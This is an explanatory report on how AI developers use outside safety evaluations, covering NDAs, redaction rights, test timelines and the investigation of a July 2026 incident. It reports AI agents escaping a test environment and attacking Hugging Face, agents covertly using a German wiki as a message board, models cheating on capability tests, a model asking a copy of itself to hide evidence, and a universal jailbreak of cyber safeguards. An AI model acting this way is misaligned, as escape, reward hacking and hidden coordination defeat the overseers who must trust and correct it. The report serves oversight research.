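# How AI developers and other sponsors use third-party evaluation findings in deployment decisions

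## Who tests AI systems from outside, and where do the results go?

In third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI system tests the system or checks the company's safety claims. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests before they release a model, and since 2023 they have also let outside organisations do so. These evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards work. The developer, not the evaluator, decides what to do with the results, and usually has a say in what the public learns.

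The *sponsor* of an evaluation commissions it or grants the access it needs. The sponsor is usually the developer, even when no payment is involved, but a public body that hires a tester before buying a system is also a sponsor. A *third-party evaluator* is the outside organisation that runs the tests or reviews the developer's evidence. An *audit* is a stricter outside check of a system or company against stated criteria, using non-public information where needed. *Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing before public release, often on a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at some stage of training that may differ from the one released.

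A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which *safeguards* (refusal training, filters, limits on who has access). Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also publish *risk reports*, written arguments about how much risk their models pose.

### From informal pilots to routine work

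METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, when it was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2024 METR described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and rejected the label of auditor, which some people had given it. Its staff had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to share their findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to inform deployment decisions. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems.

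Such work has since become routine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with developers. One dates from 2023, three from 2024, nine from 2025 and two from 2026. The drop in 2026 mostly reflects a change in the type of work, since METR also carried out two broader risk assessment exercises that year. In 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

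Some outside evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies. Previously, they often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public sees it. In September 2026 leading developers promised outsiders access similar to that of their own employees. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and system access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. OpenAI named four *embedded evaluators* in November. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the access offered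 fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### The main evaluators

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Six of them recur throughout the debate:

- METR measures how much work models can do on their own, and reviews developers' risk assessments. It takes no payment for this.
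- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology and whether biological safeguards hold.
- Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, tests models' skill at hacking.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with a large testing team. Until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
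- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

Newer outside testers include Transluce and Goodfire, two research labs now working with OpenAI, and Faculty, which is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture and is working with Anthropic.

### Five kinds of work

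Capability tests measure what a model can do. The methods range from automatically graded questions to studies that compare people working with and without the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, light automated tests take a few days to run, while the most intensive work with human experts can take several weeks. The results need interpretation, and summaries of the same test can report different headline figures. METR's "time horizon", for example, expresses capability as the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in them, and the estimate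 fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections work. Testers at the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards can support different conclusions, because a model with alarming abilities may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both kinds of test. Without the outer layer of safeguards, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

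In a method review, outside reviewers examine how the developer ran its own tests. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. Few organisations outside the big developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and shared the methods and outputs with reviewers over several weeks. The results of this review are documented more clearly than those of most outside findings. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

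Reviews of risk reports judge the developer's whole argument. METR has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, beginning with a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. One assessed the text as METR first received it, and the other took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

Outside researchers also investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They spent two days on site, then were invited back twice, for six days in total. Because there was so much material, they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their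 account is therefore less certain than readers might expect from an investigation.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives outside assessment three functions in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). For *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. For *robustness*, they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. For *supplementation*, they provide expertise that the developer lacks and design tests for it to use internally.

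An assessment's function affects what it can reveal. Someone who reviews a method on paper will miss mistakes made in running the test. Someone who reviews a safety argument reads documents describing how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Independent testing avoids both problems but costs more and depends on scarce experts. Supplementary work may never be published, because it is done for the developer. Incident investigations don't fit neatly into any of the three functions.

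The Forum treats all of this as an addition to internal safety processes and lets the developer decide the timing and depth. The AI Security Institute has broader purposes, including public confidence and the government's own preparedness. But it does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature to guarantee safety.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a biology evaluator tests a model two weeks before release and finds that the model, with its filters off, can coach a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus. The finding typically has to pass through seven stages, and the developer can influence the outcome at each one.

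The first is the agreement on scope. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the two sides agree on which model to test, on which questions and for how long. An evaluator with a contract to test hacking skills would not have found the virus problem. Short deadlines also narrow the work. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for a pre-release test of the Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of the test and, NPR reported, received four days.

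Evaluators' findings also depend on their access to the model. The biology evaluator could detect the danger only because the developer had supplied a version without the usual filters. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are intended for the public or ready for production. It provides less restricted versions, or the model's written reasoning, where it considers them necessary for a critical safety question. Findings also depend on computing resources, which developers often supply. When the AI Security Institute raised the token limit in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. An evaluator with a low token limit could therefore mistakenly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

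The evaluator then reports privately to the developer, normally under a non-disclosure agreement. Company staff can correct errors, dispute the interpretation, or fix the fault and ask for a new test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles call for time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable because details of a working jailbreak could help attackers if published before the fix. But it also means that the public may first hear of a problem when the developer can already describe it as solved.

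The developer considers the outside finding alongside its own test results. Safety staff first ask whether the model has crossed a capability threshold in the safety framework. If it has, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal safety committee may weigh the evidence before senior leaders decide. The developer chooses how much weight to give the outside result relative to its own data, which may be more reassuring. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that third-party results inform its model review process, a statement that doesn't specify how much they count.

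The developer can release the model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it. In the virus case, it might add a filter and release on schedule, or limit the model to vetted users. The evaluator has no vote, and outsiders have seen little of how companies decide. Transluce plans to study part of this process in 2027, looking at how OpenAI uses its own safety test results to judge whether a model is ready, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

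The developer also writes the system card, so it chooses whether to mention the virus finding, how much to say about it, and which other results to present with it. OpenAI told the OECD that it reports assessors' findings "where possible and relevant". A developer can also revise a card after publication. OpenAI issued the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added more on the limits of its alignment tests.

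The evaluator's own report is published last, if at all. OpenAI reviews and approves such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, as it did with METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5. Anthropic has less control under its agreement with METR. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings. When a separate report is available, readers can compare it with the system card to see what the developer left out. Otherwise, they can learn about the virus finding only from the developer's summary, and may not know it exists if the developer omits it.

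## What can developers stop evaluators from publishing?

An evaluator accepts most limits on what it can publish when it signs the contract for access to the model, before any testing. Seven terms recur in these contracts and in disputes about them. They differ in how much they let a developer withhold and in whether readers can tell that something is missing.

### The contract terms

A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) forbids the evaluator from sharing what it learns in confidence. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. One AI company's contract, seen by Reuters, bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Such agreements also limit what staff can say outside the report. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy and tells its staff to comment on AI companies only from public information, according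 to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It warns them against sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company has a model close to a certain ability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, because listeners can work out the rest by elimination. An evaluator with rules like these will find it hard to correct a developer's misleading public claim if the correction depends on confidential information.

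*Scope limits* set which model, documents, time period and questions the evaluator may examine. They can prevent the evaluator from making a finding at all, so no one has to remove it from the report.

*Publication review* is the developer's right to read an evaluator's draft before it is published. In the weak form, the developer can comment, but the evaluator decides what to change. In the strong form, the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, which gives the developer a *veto* over a finding or the whole report. A developer can describe either form as a check for confidentiality and accuracy, so the wording of the contract is a better guide to the developer's power than that description.

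A *redaction right* lets the developer remove particular passages on permitted grounds. If those grounds cover only customer data, nearly all the findings can still be published, but if they cover any non-public information, the developer can remove most of the evidence, because almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public.

*Silent exit* allows a company to withdraw from an assessment before publication without the evaluator announcing that it ever took part.

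The *redaction summary statement* is a short notice at the top of a report in which the evaluator states whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions. If important material is missing, the evaluator has to qualify the statement. The statement doesn't include the number of deletions, and the evaluator alone judges what was important.

### From the GPT-5 report to the Frontier Risk Report

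OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what was missing from the public version:

- further details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

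Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as formal oversight.

The checklist matters most of the three. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to METR's questions on it made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR's confidence therefore came partly from OpenAI's own statements, and the public could not read exactly what OpenAI had stated.

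METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published one report in May. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company had the right to approve the published text. The companies received a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

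The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. The report lost some interesting details that supported its main claims. The redaction summary statement, which says that nothing important to the conclusions is missing beyond what the text notes, can therefore appear without qualification even when a good deal has been deleted.

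Each company could also leave silently at any point until it had approved some of its own information for the report. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began and left. This option also makes favourable findings more likely to be published, because a company could read METR's private report before deciding whether to stay, and the company with the most damaging report would have had the most reason to leave.

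METR also held back voluntarily. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR linked these choices to its need for good working relationships with them. Any careful author drops weak claims, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers because a comparison could show them which companies' safeguards lag behind.

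These terms did not extend to METR's tests of single models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text. Informally, both sides understood that the staff would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

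OpenAI could have blocked one of METR's main conclusions if the test scores supporting it were confidential. METR's usual measurement was unreliable because the model cheated so often. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Even so, METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

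### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a hacking test that OpenAI was running on its agents. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to analyse the records, which METR's policy of taking no payment did not rule out.

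The two sides agreed the terms on 29 July. OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could answer seven questions, which concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other six closely resemble questions METR had already proposed publicly for investigations of this kind, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

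The agreement left out three topics from METR's public proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could still describe what the agents had done in the week of the attack.

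OpenAI had planned for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more when they asked for broader data. They received the full archive of the agents' messages only late on the last day. In the report they submitted on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They asked for a wider set of records but offered to proceed without it, provided they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data.

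After the second visit, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back for a third visit to review about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have had to rely on transcripts selected by the company that left out about 70% of the activity.

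OpenAI received six drafts between 1 and 21 August. It could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. The investigators neither quoted nor paraphrased one passage, because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to reword it.

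The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Outsiders have only the final version, so they cannot tell whether these changes made the report clearer or milder. The redaction summary statement covers the removal of information but not changes of emphasis.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI based its account partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators had not seen it before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. Their report therefore cannot be used to confirm what OpenAI wrote about the weeks before the attack or the days after it.

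### What the critics objected to

Criticism centred on who had set the terms of the investigation. In a letter to Altman, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated them, allowed data from only a single week and limited other access. He asked whether the company had denied the investigators anything they requested. The congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a plane crash investigation in this way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, reported a harsher version, in which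 the wreckage had already been destroyed and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The investigators ended up with most of the relevant records for the week of the attack, so comparing that evidence to destroyed wreckage goes too far. The complaint about time is stronger. Six days were too few for people to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

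Events soon supported the complaint about scope. In early September, outside researchers reported that AI agents, many using names that referred to OpenAI, had used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board for about two months. Nolan wrote that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known of it for weeks. The episode was evidence of a broader pattern, one of the topics the agreement had excluded. The investigators had reported in a footnote that several researchers had described the models' tendency, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards. They could pass on what they had heard, but the scope limit kept them from following it up.

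METR defended the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also thanked the company for arranging conversations with its staff. No law at the time gave METR or Redwood a right to this access. Without OpenAI's consent, the public would have had only the accounts of the companies involved.

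But METR acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive claims, but readers cannot know what they would have written, or insisted on keeping, without that concern. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the cause was structural, because such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. He wanted investigations by dozens of people from organisations with no relationship to protect, with as much time and access as they needed.

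### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators see far more of a company than people who test a finished model do, so their right to publish became contentious in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators by 8 October.

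Anthropic replied that the description did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

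Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI did not say in its denial how much it might redact. OpenAI's account of its practice also differs from the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol four months earlier, which required METR to get the company's approval to publish. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of their findings.

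Anthropic published its terms a week after the reported shift. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
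| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is better than a redaction summary statement alone because METR can object to a particular redaction as well as rate its importance.

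Evaluators on the first tier are in a weaker position. SecureBio's policy is to publish its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But it now needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review, and an evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report.

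Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's summary of its November agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI against errors and careless remarks, but if an employee warns Apollo about an undocumented problem, the public may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

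### When is a trade secret also evidence of risk?

Companies have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish. Rivals could learn from a report how a company trains its models, and an evaluator's employee could take that knowledge to another lab. METR itself thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental disclosures. Without these protections, companies would probably share less with evaluators.

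The risk that evaluators will leak secrets does not justify control over what they publish, because companies can guard against leaks in other ways. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Evaluators can also take their own precautions. METR gives unreleased models codenames, lets only the researchers on a project see a model's output, and has new staff practise answering awkward questions.

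Redaction can keep secrets out of published reports. It does little harm when the secrets have no bearing on risk, as with customers' data. Even secrets that do bear on risk can sometimes be left out without misleading readers. For example, when METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions justified on balance.

Evaluators can usually report that a model cheated in a test without revealing how the company built it. It is harder to explain why the model cheated, or to judge whether it will do so again and whether the company would notice. For that, evaluators need to know about training, computing budgets and internal monitoring, which are among the things companies guard most closely. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argued that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's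 monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

The Hugging Face investigation contains several examples of this overlap. The agents' written reasoning was the best evidence of their motives, but OpenAI limited how much of it the investigators could quote. Forlini reported OpenAI's own finding that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time, a large allowance of reasoning tokens, and a task that might be impossible. Other developers would want to know the size of that allowance. METR could say that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative detail. METR also estimated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from the records, then judged this figure too high. The report omits METR's reasons for that judgment because OpenAI treated them as intellectual property. The omission probably matters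 little to the main findings, but readers have to take METR's word for how complete its evidence was.

Model architecture may become the hardest case. Blumenthal cited warnings from safety researchers that technical changes in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat investigations like METR and Redwood's. If the researchers are right, the model's design is both a commercial secret and evidence about whether anyone can supervise it. Anthropic also keeps architecture off limits to METR. If Anthropic made a similar change, METR could test whether the model's reasoning had become harder to follow and tell the public that it had not seen the design, but it might not be able to explain the cause.

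## Do results arrive in time to affect a release?

In recent cases with clear dates, outside evaluators finished testing or gave the developer their first results between five days and two weeks before release. That leaves the developer little time to change the model itself.

| Model | Outside access | First results | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR, 15 days or three weeks | Unclear | 16 April 2025 |
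| GPT-5 | METR, three weeks of testing from 10 July | 1 August | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, two weeks from 4 November | 14 November | 19 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 8 days | Unclear; testing ended 9 April | 23 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, length unclear | Unclear; public summary 26 June | 26 June 2026 (selected partners), 9 July (public) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, length unclear | Unclear; public summary 22 September | September 2026 |

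According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR's work on those models took 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Both may be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The GPT-5 dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it, and miclchen spot-checked the results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR's first access to GPT-5 came 20 business days before release. METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 began fewer than 20 business days before release.

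### Six days to act on GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August, so it had three full working days between receiving the results and the release.

In that time OpenAI could have postponed the release, offered the model to fewer users, tightened a filter or rewritten part of the system card. It would hardly have had time to retrain the model and have METR repeat a three-week evaluation. METR was also looking for dangerous abilities that are hard to filter out, such as speeding up AI research dramatically or keeping itself running outside human control. If METR had found either in the model, OpenAI would probably have had to delay or withhold it. METR judged both unlikely, so OpenAI did not face that choice.

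Companies can fix safeguards faster, but someone still has to check that the fix works. After the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The version OpenAI then gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

### What a short test can miss

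Some evaluators have had much less time than METR had with GPT-5. The AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the institute had three working days. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of that model 12 days before release and a second one two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop (miclchen quotes the explanation from Anthropic's system card).

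Apollo's decision at least made the gap visible. An evaluator that does report after a short test may understate what the model can do, because it takes time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. METR had access to o1-preview for six days in 2024 and could not confidently put an upper limit on its capabilities. TechCrunch reported that METR tested o3 using only simple software to let the model act as an agent, and expected more effort to produce higher scores. A company that relies on such scores may therefore think its model is safer than it is.

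Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR could use AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR reported that it also found many cases of cheating this way.

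### How much access each company gives

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the companies' outside testing, based partly on their answers to a survey. In the table, "helpful-only" means a version of a model trained to comply even with unsafe requests.

| Company and model | Longest access | Deepest access | Testing and wide internal use |
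|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure | Early snapshot | No information |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Tests finished afterwards |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | No information |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Tests finished first |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | Helpful-only or base model | Tests finished first |

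The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check the claim with them. Google did not name its evaluators either. The figures also describe the longest access any evaluator had, and others may have had far less. Some survey answers may describe plans: in the July 2025 survey, Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai, reported more than three weeks of access but also wrote that it *intended* to share its model with evaluators.

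That survey, also by the Future of Life Institute, listed two levels of access deeper than a helpful-only model. One let the evaluator retrain the model without safety checks, and the other gave direct access to its weights or internal activity. Neither OpenAI nor Zhipu selected either level, and xAI reported no outside testing before release. OpenAI also capped how many queries evaluators could send, though it allowed them more than ordinary customers. Such a cap can effectively shorten a test, because an evaluator with three weeks may still be unable to run every experiment it has planned.

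### Testing a model that is still changing

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. They can give evaluators more time by sharing an early checkpoint, but the released model may behave differently. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time to act on the results.

METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how problems with a checkpoint can delay an evaluation. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR that the second was final, but on 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It could repeat the tests quickly because it already had the tasks and the software to run them. But more than a week of the two-week evaluation had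 passed before METR could collect most of the results it published.

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that, according to OpenAI, differed slightly from the released model. SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released version and report any differences as needed. The repeat tests would show whether the original results still held, but only after the model was public.

Further training after an evaluation may make a model more capable than the version that evaluators found harmless. It may also remove a fault they reported, in which case the company can reasonably reply that the finding is out of date. Outsiders can settle such a dispute only by testing both versions.

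Even when evaluators test the final version, the company can change it later. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In August OpenAI put an updated model with the same name into ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its safety documentation, but a reader who knows only the model's name could easily apply METR's results to the wrong version.

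### Use inside the company

By the time outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5, OpenAI was already using it widely inside the company. Their results could still affect the public release but came too late to inform the decision to use the model internally. For risks such as a model sabotaging research or escaping human control, the internal decision may matter more. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

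Internal use also produces evidence that a launch test cannot. OpenAI caught several incidents while monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company, and it shared them with METR. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. However, internal use had already exposed employees to whatever risk the model posed.

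METR has tried to allow for this delay by forecasting. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach six months later, assuming that the company could have been using an equally capable model internally 60 days before release. The worst case was about 13 hours by April 2026, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

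A forecast like this can give a company months of notice, but only if progress follows the past trend, and METR could not rule out a sudden break from it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have provided a rough check on the forecast in June 2026, but it cheated too often for METR to measure it reliably.

### Why developers keep launch testing short

OpenAI's main argument is that testing continues after release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes starting with strict safeguards, learning from real use and fixing new jailbreaks as people report them. The company also prefers testers who have worked on earlier models, because they already know its systems. It argues that delaying release has a downside too. GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them, so early access could help defenders before attackers catch up.

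The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol partly support this argument. Four private testing organisations had access from 3 June, more than a month before the public release, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before releasing the model. The AI Security Institute tested in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. A few extra weeks would probably not have produced a model that nobody could jailbreak.

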